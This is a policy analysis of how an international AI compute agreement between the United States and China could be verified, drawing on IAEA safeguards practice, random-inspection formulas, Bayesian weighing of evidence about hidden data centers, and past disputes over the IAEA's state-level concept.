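The tailored plan costs the same in the producing state but detects far more, assuming the factory inspector cuts the error in production to 1 percent. In the importing state, it costs less than half as much and detects missing new chips equally well. But if the cameras failed, the removal of chips from a declared data center might go unnoticed for most of a year, instead of three months at most.

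One inspector may also be far too few for a chip factory. The United States kept thirty inspectors beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. Keeping thirty inspectors at a single chip factory every day would take almost 11,000 inspector-days a year, and the tailored plan would cost much more than the fixed one. The tailored plan might still be worth the money, since more visits to data centers could not fix the producing state's records.

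Better fixed criteria would close part of the gap. A rulebook could require inspectors at every chip factory, but too many inspectors would still go to the importing state's data centers unless the rules also accounted for how well each state tracked its chips. Rules that did so would be close to a state-level approach. The easiest arrangement for a new verification body to defend would probably be a fixed minimum number of visits to every large data center and chip factory, with additional visits based on the six factors.

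Such a plan would put inspectors in China's chip factories, but the factories that supply American companies are mostly in Taiwan, so the United States would bear a lighter visible burden than China.

### How many sites to visit at random

Analysts won't always know which buildings to suspect. Inspectors can then visit sites at random, using the same formula as for chips in a declared data center:

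n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of candidate sites, d is the number of undeclared data centers among them, b is the accepted chance of missing all d, and n is the number of visits. If inspectors visit n of the N sites, they miss any particular undeclared data center with probability 1 − n/N, and they miss all d with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

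A 1982 IAEA statistical manual applies the formula to a fuel plant with 12,000 items of 20 kilograms each. To divert 1,500 kilograms of uranium by falsifying whole items, the operator would have to falsify 75 of them. Inspectors would need to check 470 items for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one falsified item. The formula is approximate, but an exact method never saves more than three samples in cases relevant to safeguards, according to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

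The next table applies the formula to 10,000 candidate buildings, with a 5 percent chance of missing every undeclared data center.

| Undeclared data centers | Random visits needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 300 |
| 50 | about 580 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
| 2 | about 7,800 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Inspectors who choose sites at random need about a fifth as many visits as the IAEA's yearly total of verification activities if a state spreads its hidden chips over 50 buildings, but more than three times that total if it puts them all in one. Random inspection is therefore a good defense against a training run split among many small sites, which satellites would probably miss.

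Inspectors need information to find one large site. Suppose analysts use power records, satellite images and chip shipment records to narrow the 10,000 candidates to 100, with a 90 percent chance that the hidden data center is among them. Inspectors who visit all 100 have a 90 percent chance of finding it, whereas they would need to visit 9,000 sites chosen at random to have the same chance. Large data centers are also the most likely to leave such evidence.

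If one of the 10,000 buildings hid a data center and inspectors had a 50 percent chance of recognizing it when they entered, visiting every building would give them only a 50 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors would therefore need access to locked rooms and electrical equipment. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the design of declared data centers, in case the operator has built hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

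Some random visits would be worth keeping even with good information. A state that learns which signs analysts look for can avoid them or plant false ones elsewhere, but it cannot predict which sites will be drawn at random. Random visits also show how often the analysts are wrong. If inspectors kept finding undeclared chips in buildings that analysts had not suspected, the analysts would need to change how they decide which buildings are suspicious.

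### Inspections after an anomaly

Some visits follow from a specific contradiction. The IAEA's examples include a satellite image that shows a building not on the state's site map, and a measurement that does not match the declared material. As with a tip from another government, the agency asks the state for an explanation before it asks for a visit, since the cause may be a clerical error.

For AI, an anomaly could be a data center that uses far more electricity than its declared chips need, a chip whose serial number appears at two sites, or a shipment that the exporter reports but the importer does not. A verification body could resolve many of these remotely. For example, if a serial number appeared twice, the body could ask both operators for a photograph of the chip the same day.

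The draft by Scher and colleagues sets short deadlines. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the agreement's Executive Council then calls for a challenge inspection, the host state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which would make it harder to remove the chips.

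Even so, inspectors might arrive about six days after the complaint if the council decided immediately. A data center with 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's cap in half that time, so inspectors might have to look for evidence of a finished run in logs and stored models. The delay would matter much less under an advance-notice agreement with a high threshold.

### When the suspect can block an inspection

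The draft's larger weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. Either could also reject individual inspectors, because the inspected party and the requesting party must each approve the team.

The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention makes inspections harder to block. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that a member that suspects another of a violation brings its inspection request to an Executive Council of 41 elected members. Under the convention's text, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. A two-member council could apply the same principle by letting an inspection requested by either member go ahead unless both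 voted to stop it.

Either country could then harass the other with requests, which is one reason to limit them. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. If inspectors chose 20 of 10,000 buildings at random, they would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of 50 hidden data centers, and a 0.2 percent chance if there were only one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single hidden site in 20 visits, analysts would have to narrow the candidates to about 21. Random visits would need a separate, much larger quota.

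Changing the voting rule would not help if governments were unwilling to request an inspection. Other states rarely accuse a violator that a great power protects, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers for such cases. The triggers would use data from power grids, semiconductor exports, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from operators. The United States and China would agree to the triggers before anyone knew whom they would affect.

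Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be. If a verification body checked 1,000 data centers every week, it would make 52,000 checks a year. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, false alarms would lead to about 520 inspections a year, or ten a week. If a trigger required two independent signals, each with that rate, there would be about five false alarms a year. But many signals are not independent. For example, when an operator installs a new type of chip, power use and network traffic may both change at once.

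A stricter trigger also misses more violations. If each signal independently detected 80 percent of real violations, requiring both would detect only 64 percent. A verification body could avoid some of this loss by letting one signal trigger a request for records and two trigger a visit.

A state that knew the exact threshold could keep its power use just below it. If the threshold were secret, however, the inspected state could not tell whether the inspection had been triggered automatically or arranged by a rival. One compromise would be to publish the rule and check a random sample of sites that had not triggered it.

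Automatic triggers would work best at declared data centers, where operators would supply regular data. Only outside evidence, such as a missing shipment or trustworthy electricity records, could trigger an inspection of a hidden data center.

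## Turning the evidence into a finding about a state

After an inspection, verifiers still have to decide what the results mean. A building may be empty because it never held chips, or because somebody removed them before the inspectors arrived. The IAEA deals with this through state evaluation, in which it continually compares everything it knows about a state to see whether the information is consistent. Once a year, it uses this comparison to conclude whether the state is keeping its safeguards agreement.

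### Three streams of information

In a 2014 clarification to its Board, the IAEA sorted the information into three categories: reports from the state, results of the agency's own activities, and everything else.

State reports are the largest stream of information. Besides accounting entries, the agency was receiving about 2,100 declarations a year under additional protocols. Staff check whether each report is consistent with itself, with other states' reports and with unrelated records. For example, if two countries do nuclear research together, both should declare it. Some medical equipment is shielded with depleted uranium, so staff also compare a state's declared stock with a directory of radiotherapy centers.

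The agency collects its own measurements, samples and camera footage. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) puts the 2025 totals at nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. If a sample does not match the state's declaration, staff check for their own mistakes, such as a wrong label or laboratory contamination, then ask the state about anything they cannot explain.

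The remaining information includes open sources, tips from other governments and commercial satellite images, of which the agency acquired more than 2,800 in 2025. When analysts read an article about nuclear research, they check whether the source is credible and whether the technical claims make sense. They drop the article if the research isn't relevant to safeguards.

Because most of the IAEA's information comes from state reports and its own activities, one unreliable article rarely does much harm. An AI verification body would depend far more on outside sources in its first years, so errors in them could easily distort its findings.

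### From the evaluation group to the Board

The IAEA has a state evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement. A country officer leads each group, which includes specialists in the kinds of nuclear facilities the state has. The group also plans the state's inspections, so its members know what each visit should have been able to detect. But this means they judge the results of their own plan, which makes outside review important.

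The group puts its findings in a state evaluation report. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, in *IAEA Safeguards*, a paper from a dialogue between Russian and American experts, describe the next steps:

1. The director of the division that handles inspections in the state approves the findings.
2. A committee within the safeguards department discusses them and recommends a conclusion to the Director General.
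3. The Director General considers the recommendation and reports to the Board in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report.

A separate section of the department also checks the quality of the evaluation reports. Before the agency draws a conclusion, it must have done enough work in the state, addressed every anomaly, and found nothing that "in its judgement" would be a safeguards concern. That phrase leaves the agency open to the charge of subjectivity, which some member states have made.

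An AI verification body could copy this procedure, with specialists in chips, electricity and trade in each group. But the IAEA's reviewers below the Director General all work in the same department, and a joint US-Chinese secretariat would probably need reviewers who are more independent. Neither government would readily accept a finding that only the other country's nationals had written and reviewed.

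### "No indication found" and "none exists"

The IAEA promises credible assurance that states are keeping their agreements, because absolute assurance is impossible. Even small doubts add up across many states. If the agency were 99 percent sure about each of 75 states, and any mistakes were independent, there would be a 53 percent chance that it was wrong about at least one.

The wording of the IAEA's findings has become more careful over time. According to Hibbs and colleagues, the agency generally stated in early annual reports that states had diverted no safeguarded material, or that it had accounted for all such material. These statements did not cover undeclared sites like Iraq's. In its statement for 1991, the agency admitted that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection". In the report for 1999, it used a new formula for two states with additional protocols, stating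 that it had "found no indication" that either had diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities.

"No indication found" describes the result of a search, so its value depends on how likely the search was to find a violation. The IAEA sets detection probabilities for declared material. Less is known about its search for undeclared activities, which matters most for finding a secret program. The agency specifies the amount of work for that search only in general terms, and Hibbs and colleagues would like to know more about how it measures its performance there.

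The broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, goes further than the findings behind it. Readers can easily take it as proof that no secret program exists. A 2002 IAEA document acknowledged that all safeguards conclusions are uncertain, and Hibbs and colleagues suggest that the IAEA repeat this in its annual reports.

In an AI agreement, the same words would be fairly reassuring about a site with 40,000 chips, but would give almost no assurance about the few hundred chips that could break the cap Scher and colleagues propose.

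### The latest conclusions

The table shows the conclusions for 2024, using the IAEA's figures.

| Conclusion | Type of agreement | States |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | Comprehensive, with additional protocol | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; evaluation of possible undeclared material continues | Comprehensive, with additional protocol | 61 |
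| Declared material remained in peaceful use | Comprehensive, without additional protocol | 31 |
| Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful use, apart from permitted withdrawals | Voluntary offer | 5 |
| Listed material and facilities remained in peaceful use | Item-specific | 3 |
| No conclusion | Comprehensive | 15 |

For 2025, the number of broader conclusions stayed at 75, while the number of states still under evaluation rose to 63.

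The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about states with an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The old version suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the agency's right to verify it. The agency counted 13 such states in mid-2025. Most of them probably have nothing to hide, but the agency has no evidence to support that conclusion.

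The agency can also limit a conclusion to part of a state's program. For 2025, it drew no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, according to the European Union. For Ukraine, where the war kept inspectors from some declared material, it could not draw the broader conclusion but did draw a narrower one.

An AI verification body would need the option of neither clearing nor accusing a state. Without it, the body would be under pressure to clear states it had not been able to check.

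### Three signs of a hidden data center

Suppose verifiers are checking an agreement that requires advance notice of large training runs. They have three reasons to suspect that a state has a hidden data center. The state's chip balance has a gap of 40,000 chips. The verifiers' electricity meters show that an industrial site uses 50 megawatts more than its declared business needs. A leaked record shows that a contractor bought networking equipment for a large cluster. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, such as a counting error, a new furnace or an order for a declared site.

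A simple calculation shows how much the signs should matter together. It is an illustration, and the IAEA does not evaluate states this way. The likelihood ratio of a sign is how many times more likely verifiers are to see it if there is a hidden data center than if there is not. If the signs are independent, then

odds afterward = odds beforehand × ratio for each sign

The odds are the probability that the data center exists divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. The ratios in the table are invented.

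| Sign | Chance of seeing it if there is a hidden data center | Chance of seeing it if there is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting at 5% | Probability, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip gap | 40% | 10% | 4 | 17% | 50% |
| Power load | 30% | 10% | 3 | 39% | 75% |
| Procurement record | 20% | 10% | 2 | 56% | 86% |

None of the signs is strong alone. Together they raise a 5 percent suspicion to 56 percent, which would easily justify an inspection.

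Suppose that one informant supplied the shipping records behind the chip gap, as well as the meter readings and the procurement record. If the informant invented the story, all three signs are false. Agreement between signs adds confidence only if they could have been wrong separately, so the verifiers should count just the first, and the probability falls back to 17 percent.

Many real cases would fall in between. An analyst who learns about the chip gap may look harder for unusual power use, and will find more of it whether or not the state is cheating. The ratio for the power load might then be 1.5 instead of 3. An evaluation group should therefore record where each piece of information came from and why someone looked for it.

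The ratios would be rough guesses at first. Verifiers could improve them by recording how often unexplained power loads turn out to be innocent. Estimating how often a hidden data center produces such a load would be much harder, because verifiers might never see a confirmed case.

### Two honest analysts, two findings

Two analysts who agree about all the evidence could still arrive at the different probabilities in the last two columns of the table. One started with a 5 percent probability that the state was in violation, and the other started with 20 percent, perhaps because the state broke an earlier agreement. If the verification body reports a violation when the probability passes 75 percent, only the second analyst would report one, even though neither has made a mistake or acted in bad faith.

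An inspection that found nothing would lower both estimates but not make them equal. Suppose inspectors visit the industrial site, with an 80 percent chance of finding a hidden data center if one exists, and find no chips. The first analyst's estimate falls from 56 to 20 percent, and the second's from 86 to 55 percent. A second visit that also found nothing would lower them to about 5 and 19 percent, if it had the same chance of detection and its chance of missing the chips were independent of the first visit's.

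A joint secretariat might have American and Chinese analysts who are suspicious of each other's countries. It could require every group of analysts to repeat its calculation starting from several levels of suspicion. The analysts' disagreement would not matter much unless the answer changed, in which case the group would need more evidence.

### What a finding should say

The simplest finding is a yes or no on whether the state has complied. It is hard to misunderstand, and governments can attach consequences to it in advance. But it treats a conclusion held with 76 percent confidence the same as one held with 99 percent. Mistakes are also harmful. A body that evaluated 100 complying states a year and wrongly accused 1 percent of them would make about one false accusation a year. Hibbs and colleagues list the probability of a false alarm among the four numbers that guided early nuclear safeguards,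 and a body verifying an AI agreement would have to set that probability too.

A graded finding could give a probability or a level of confidence, such as low, moderate or high. Each government could then decide how much doubt to accept. But a probability would look more exact than the guesses behind it. If a finding put the probability of a violation at 56 percent, the state's rivals would probably quote it as "more likely than not", while the state would point to the 44 percent chance that it was innocent.

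The third form is a list of unresolved questions, with the evidence for each and the state's reply. It is the most useful form for a state that wants to clear its name, because the state can see what inspectors still need. Governments can also check the facts without accepting anyone's probability estimates. However, readers may not know whether ten small questions matter more than one serious one, and open countries would probably get longer lists.

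The best choice is probably a combination. The body could publish a conclusion from a few fixed categories, including "no conclusion", and say how likely its search was to detect a violation if there was one. Member governments would also get the list of questions and the range of probabilities. A finding of violation would require direct evidence, such as chips in an undeclared building, so that it never rested on a calculation alone.

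Public findings would also help outside experts check the body's work. In *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna asked that the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2025 and its background be published. Hibbs and colleagues want the agency to explain more about how it reaches its conclusions, which they argue it could do without revealing sensitive information.

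### Yearly conclusions and three-month training runs

Daley asks whether verifiers would detect a violation soon enough for the detection to be useful. The IAEA draws its conclusions for each calendar year after the year ends, and its Board discussed the 2025 conclusions in June 2026. A 90-day training run that began on January 1, 2025, would have ended more than 14 months before that meeting.

The IAEA's evaluation groups work throughout the year, and the agency can raise concerns before its annual report. It also sends the Board quarterly reports on Iran. Even a yearly conclusion often comes in time to influence what governments do, because many nuclear programs develop over years. A yearly conclusion about AI, however, would mostly describe training runs that had already finished.

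A rough calculation shows how much faster an AI verification body would need to be. Suppose a 90-day run leaves a sign on its first day, but verifiers notice it only when their next set of data arrives. They then take 14 days to evaluate the sign and another six to ask for an explanation and enter the site.

| How often data arrive | Longest delay before inspectors enter | State of the 90-day run |
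|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 385 days | Finished 295 days earlier |
| Quarterly | 110 days | Finished 20 days earlier |
| Monthly | 50 days | 40 days left |
| Daily | 21 days | 69 days left |

Monthly data would be tolerable for a run of this length. With daily data, most of the remaining delay comes from the evaluation itself. To shorten it, the body would need software to compare new data with declarations automatically, analysts on duty every day, and deadlines for states' replies. It would also need authority to request an inspection before the group finished its full report.

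The IAEA has begun to automate some of this work. It is expanding its continuous monitoring alerts and has authorized software to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada. Its digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems work more than 99.9 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent, a body that received a daily report from each of 1,000 data centers would have about one failure a day, and someone would have to find out whether the operator had caused it.

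Continuous evaluation also makes it easy to count the same evidence repeatedly. If analysts counted an unexplained power load with a likelihood ratio of 3 as new evidence every week, their suspicion would rise from 5 percent to 81 percent in four weeks, although nothing had changed. They should update their estimate only when they learn something new, such as the state's failure to answer by the deadline.

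None of this would be fast enough for the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, because a large declared data center could exceed it within days. Verifiers would have to approve large jobs in advance and use evaluation to check whether that control had failed.

### When a question outlasts the violation

Some questions will still be open when the training run ends. In May 2025, the IAEA issued its assessment of an Iranian program that had ended in the early 2000s. The assessment was still useful despite the delay, because uranium from such a program can still exist decades later.

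Chips that have finished a secret training run can go back to ordinary work. The state could register them as a late delivery, and the gap in the chip balance would disappear. Inspectors could no longer stop the run, so they would need to find out what the resulting model could do, who had copies and whether anyone was using it.

The finding would also lose value quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, other developers could match the secret model with a ninth of the compute after two years. A late finding would still matter for penalties and for deciding how far to trust the state's next declaration, but it would do little to protect anyone from the model.

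A state that had cheated would therefore gain by answering slowly. To reduce that gain, an agreement could require operators to keep their logs for several years. It could also set a deadline for answering serious questions, perhaps 30 days, after which the verification body would automatically report that it could not draw a conclusion about the state. The report should give the reason for the delay, since a war or a damaged building may have prevented the state from answering.

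### How much doubt to accept

However good the evaluation is, governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. Suppose one government values an agreement at 10 units and expects to lose 100 from a hidden violation. It benefits from the agreement as long as the chance of a violation is below 10 percent. If another government values the agreement equally but expects to lose 500, its limit is 2 percent. If both agreed with a finding that put the chance at 5 percent, the first would stay in the agreement and the second would leave.

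More inspections might bring the estimate below 2 percent, but they would also reveal more about the inspected state. Governments might never agree on how harmful a violation would be, particularly if one of them believes a lead in AI would be permanent.

Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. They recall that fear of a Soviet first strike never fully disappeared from American strategy. They see similar fears in AI, that a superintelligence will escape control and that a rival will cross a critical threshold first.

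In the hidden data center example, an analyst who assumed the worst might start with a 50 percent suspicion. The same three signs would raise it to 96 percent, and a visit that found nothing would lower it only to 83 percent. The state would have great difficulty clearing itself, however honestly it behaved, and would have less reason to let inspectors in.

Verifiers still need to imagine worst cases when they list the ways a state could cheat, or they will fail to look for some of them. A small chance of a disaster can also justify an expensive inspection. But the severity of a violation is not evidence that one is happening. If analysts rate a violation as more likely because it would be terrible, governments that then weigh the harm themselves will count it twice.

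## Objections about bias and discretion, and how they would change for AI

Governments will act on a finding only if they believe inspectors would have judged any other state the same way. Between 2012 and 2014, Russia and several other IAEA members argued that the state-level concept put this at risk. The agency answered some of their objections well and others only in part. A body verifying an AI agreement would face most of the same objections.

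### How the dispute began

The agency's choice of words caused some of the trouble. An advisory group had coined the phrase "information-driven safeguards" to mean that the agency would make better use of everything it knew, including its inspectors' own measurements. According to Mayhew, a few governments took it to mean that intelligence would drive inspections, and the agency stopped using the phrase after 2011. A 2010 speech by the head of the safeguards department also led many diplomats to think the state-level concept was new. The staff had described the concept for years in long technical reports, but some diplomats had probably never studied it, because many embassies in Vienna are small and their diplomats change posts often.

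In June 2011, the Board relied largely on American intelligence in finding that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement. A year later, the Board received an annual report that described the six state-specific factors and the evaluation groups in more detail than before. Russia objected strongly, and other members shared some of its concerns.

The IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2012) covers a debate that September in a committee of the General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states. Russia complained that the secretariat (the agency's staff) was developing state-level approaches "behind closed doors" and that these approaches could bring politics into a technical exercise. Iran gave a similar warning. Argentina did not object to the substance but wanted more information, and Nigeria considered the concept unfinished. Canada replied that the agency had used a state-level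 approach there for seven years and had become more efficient as a result. Australia said it had been under one for more than ten years, and the United States said the concept was neither new nor radical.

Russia answered that Canada and Australia were describing integrated safeguards, the lighter inspection schedule that a state can get after the broader conclusion. Russia said that the Board had agreed to that scheme in 2002, but that the new approaches went further and involved asking states to accept measures outside their agreements.

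The General Conference asked for a report, and IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) listed the six factors and ruled out using them to rate or grade states. The 11-page report made the dispute worse. Mayhew recounts that one senior official told members the state-level concept differed from integrated safeguards, while another told them the two were the same. The staff then spent most of a year collecting written questions and holding six technical meetings to answer them. Members responded far better to the much longer clarification issued in August 2014. The next month, they adopted a resolution by consensus that required close consultation with each state and the state's agreement on practical arrangements for any new measures in the field.

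### Russia's motives

Russia had little at stake in inspections of its own facilities, because its voluntary offer agreement covers only selected ones. After about three dozen conversations, meetings and interviews, Hibbs (2012), in *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, could not determine exactly what Russia objected to. Most of the people he asked thought Russia's real quarrel was with the United States. Hibbs had already reported Russia's fear that the IAEA's use of intelligence could help justify an American attack on another country. His contacts also cited Libya, Syria and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

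Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, added that President Vladimir Putin had told Russia's ambassadors in July 2012 to defend national interests more vigorously. Russian diplomats also knew that several of the senior officials who guided the new methods had worked for American government laboratories and agencies. But in the early 1990s Russia had itself given the agency intelligence about South Africa's weapons work, and in 2002 it supported the agency's doubts about American claims that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

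Hibbs still said Russia had raised good questions that the agency had to answer. That seems right, because a government can point out a real weakness for selfish reasons.

### Whether the agency had a mandate

Russia argued that the Board had approved the structure and content of comprehensive safeguards agreements, so it should also approve any change in the concepts behind them. Britain replied that state-level approaches required no change to the legal basis of safeguards. Mayhew agrees that the staff can change their techniques without the Board's approval, but thinks they should have kept members better informed.

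Some states went further and claimed that the agency could look for undeclared material only under an additional protocol. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood (2014), a senior lawyer at the agency until 2013, saw this claim as the greater danger. Her evidence against it is strong. The negotiators of the model agreement rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a state reported. In 1991, years before additional protocols existed, members asked the agency to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete.

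Other critics accepted that inspectors could follow up signs of undeclared activity but denied that they could search for such signs. Rockwood answers with a story Hans Blix, then head of the agency, told in 1995 about a person who looks for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there. If these critics had won, a state without an additional protocol, such as Iran, could have stopped the agency from investigating. Inspectors might have gone back to the methods that missed Iraq's program.

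By October 2014, Russia had accepted that the agency could use all relevant information and assess signs of undeclared activities in a state without an additional protocol. Grigory Berdennikov said so in a speech reproduced in Arms Control Law's *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014). He wanted the staff to ask the state for an explanation first and take any unsatisfactory answer to the Board, so that the search did not become an "endless quest". He also welcomed the agency's promise that the concept would create no new rights or obligations.

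The secretariat and its defenders have largely answered the legal objection. The political objection remains, partly because the Director General asked the Board only to take note of the 2013 and 2014 reports, a formula Rockwood describes as neutral. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Mikhail Kondratenkov said state-level approaches would remain "merely an experiment" until the Board received a comprehensive report for its decision (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). By the end of 2019, the agency had already written such approaches for 131 states, which held 97 percent of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements.

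### Different effort for similar states

Berdennikov preferred the old system partly because it set the same requirements for each type of facility in every state with the same legal obligations. In his speech, he warned that flexible inspections could become a way to pressure some countries and reward others for political loyalty.

The secretariat promised uniform procedures and common objectives for all states with the same type of agreement. It also denied that it aimed to shift inspections from one group of states to another. But it never promised equal numbers of inspections, because the concept is meant to fit inspections to each state's circumstances.

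The IAEA's 2014 figures show that it was already spending very different amounts on different groups of states. About 8 percent of the safeguards budget went to 54 states that had an additional protocol but no broader conclusion, and more than twice that share went to states with comprehensive agreements but no additional protocol, although each group held about 2 percent of safeguarded material. The figures do not show how many facilities each group had, so they are not evidence of unfairness, but a government might reasonably ask for an explanation.

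Developing countries worried more specifically about one of the factors, the technical quality of a state's own accounting system. Mayhew reports that one country close to qualifying for integrated safeguards feared that a weak system might also keep it from getting the broader conclusion. The agency does not treat the factors as minimum requirements, and since 2004 it has sent advisory missions to help states improve. A weak system still leads to more inspections, which is reasonable but probably burdens poorer states most.

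Russia also complained of double standards. According to Hibbs, it resented that South Korea had avoided a finding of non-compliance in 2005, despite failing to report that it had enriched uranium with a laser, while Iran had faced years of pressure. Many experts considered Iran's deception far worse, and the South Korean decision had little to do with the state-level concept. But governments judge the agency's fairness by its best-known cases as well as its procedures.

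Outsiders still cannot check whether the agency treats similar states alike. Each state-level approach is an internal document, and the agency discusses only the relevant parts with the state concerned. A government therefore cannot compare its own approach with another state's.

### How much the factors leave to judgment

The agency had declared its list of six factors complete, but Berdennikov pointed out that the list illustrated each factor only with examples. He thought that almost anything could count as a capability "related" to the nuclear fuel cycle. He also considered a state's cooperation and the agency's past experience there to be subjective factors because they depended on the staff's opinions.

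Mayhew finds the agency's reply on cooperation convincing, because time stamps show when a report arrived and how long a visa took. The agency also measures its own punctuality, such as how quickly it sends a state its inspection results. Mayhew also cites the safeguards specialist Jill Cooley, who says that poor cooperation does not change the paths a state could take to a weapon, so it should not change what inspectors try to detect.

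The agency's past experience with a state can be just as factual a basis for its decisions. In 2019, it could not renew its broader conclusion for Libya because inspectors could not reach every site during the civil war, a decision that required no opinion about Libya's intentions.

The search for hidden sites leaves more room for judgment, because the agency has said little about how much work is enough. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), the product of a two-year dialogue between Russian and American experts, called for measurable performance targets and a clear description of those for undeclared activities. The agency had started a project in 2019 to develop such targets and to standardize its path analysis. This should reduce individual analysts' discretion, but member states need to see the targets to judge by how much.

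### Intelligence, money and staff

The two sides' biggest remaining disagreement was about intelligence. The secretariat promised that its experts would check every tip. Berdennikov wanted it to disclose the origin of any information that did not come from its own inspections, and to defend that information in an open discussion at the Board. He also wanted to bar tips unless the informant submitted them officially and openly. Otherwise, he argued, some intelligence services might try to turn the safeguards department into their own branch.

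The agency has sometimes rejected information from powerful governments. Mayhew recalls that when the United States used falsified information to justify the invasion of Iraq, the agency quickly concluded that the information was not authentic. But the accused state often has no way to check the agency's work. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, said in an interview by Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that governments supplying intelligence often insist that the agency keep their identity secret and may forbid it to share the material with the accused state. Rauf thinks that reliance on such material gradually politicized the state-level approach.

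Rauf also sees funding as a possible source of bias. American nuclear weapons laboratories funded some of the early work on the approach, and the United States pays about 25 percent of the agency's regular budget and makes large voluntary contributions. Russia and China pay much less. Rauf does not conclude that the agency simply serves its largest donor. Member states can comment on the agency's methods as it develops them, and he thinks its reputation for technical independence has recovered under Rafael Grossi.

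Later talks narrowed the disagreement over intelligence. In the NTI report, Berdennikov and three co-authors wrote that the staff should describe to the Board the information behind a conclusion and be ready to defend it. They did not repeat his demand that the staff disclose where the information came from. But no procedure can show an accused state all the evidence and also protect a secret source, so this objection will probably always remain.

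### How the objections change for AI

Some of these objections would be easier to answer for AI, but each could also become more serious in another way.

| Objection | Why it could shrink | Why it could grow |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate | A new treaty can authorize whole-state assessment in its text | Inspection methods would need frequent revision |
| Unequal treatment | The United States and China could accept identical obligations | With so few states, bias would be hard to detect |
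| Too much judgment | Inspectors can count chips | The same chips do permitted and forbidden work, and governments have not agreed how much compute is dangerous |
| Biased information | Any party can check satellite images and company filings | Most secret tips would come from rivals |
| Dependent staff | The two governments could share posts and costs equally | The experts and AI tools would come largely from the companies under assessment |

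An AI agreement could settle most of the mandate dispute in advance by stating that inspectors will assess whole countries, listing the kinds of information they may use and specifying who can change the list. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect that inspection procedures for AI would need continuous revision, because AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures, which date from 1997, still largely work.

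The procedures would soon be out of date if every revision needed the consent of both governments, but Russia's complaint would apply again if the staff could revise anything. It would be sensible to let the staff change sensors and sampling methods, but require the governments to approve changes to thresholds, factors and permitted sources.

Equal obligations would remove one cause of resentment, since nuclear safeguards impose the lightest obligations on the leading powers. The same rule could still affect two countries differently. If developers in one country needed half as much compute as their rivals to reach a given ability, a shared cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would let them train models that their rivals would need 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match. Each government would probably favor whichever measure suited its own industry.

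A small membership would also make unequal treatment harder to detect. The IAEA's reviewers can compare the plans for many states with similar reactors. A body that mainly assessed the United States and China could only compare the two with each other, and they have different chips, companies and laws. If it inspected one of them more often, nobody could easily tell whether it had a good reason. Either government could also retaliate by withholding its funding, which would halve the body's budget if the two split the costs equally.

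### Counting chips and judging what they are for

Inspectors from rival countries should be able to agree on whether a building holds 20,000 chips, but they may disagree about what the chips are for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train either medical models or cyberweapons. They expect that inspectors will have to ask whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present.

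Uranium can also serve peaceful or military purposes, which weakens the contrast with nuclear safeguards. The IAEA avoids many arguments about purpose by counting the material, and an AI agreement could do something similar by counting floating-point operations (FLOP).

Even then, inspectors would need careful definitions. Suppose a developer runs three training jobs of 4 × 10²³ FLOP each, under a cap of 10²⁴. All three are legal if they are separate experiments, but if each job continues training the previous job's model, they add up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and break the cap. The agreement could avoid a dispute about the developer's intentions by counting all the training that contributed to a model's final weights.

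Scher and colleagues would add to their cap a ban on research that makes AI more capable, but this ban is much harder to define this way. The same experiment might make a model both safer and more capable, and each government would have an incentive to classify its own research as permitted.

Governments would also argue about the threshold, since the limits in proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. A state that slightly exceeded the limit could insist that its model was harmless, while a rival could call a model just under the limit dangerous. Inspectors should therefore report only whether a run exceeded the limit and let governments judge whether the model is dangerous. This would work especially well for an agreement that requires advance notice of training runs, because an undeclared run would be a violation whatever the model could do.

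### Rivals as informants

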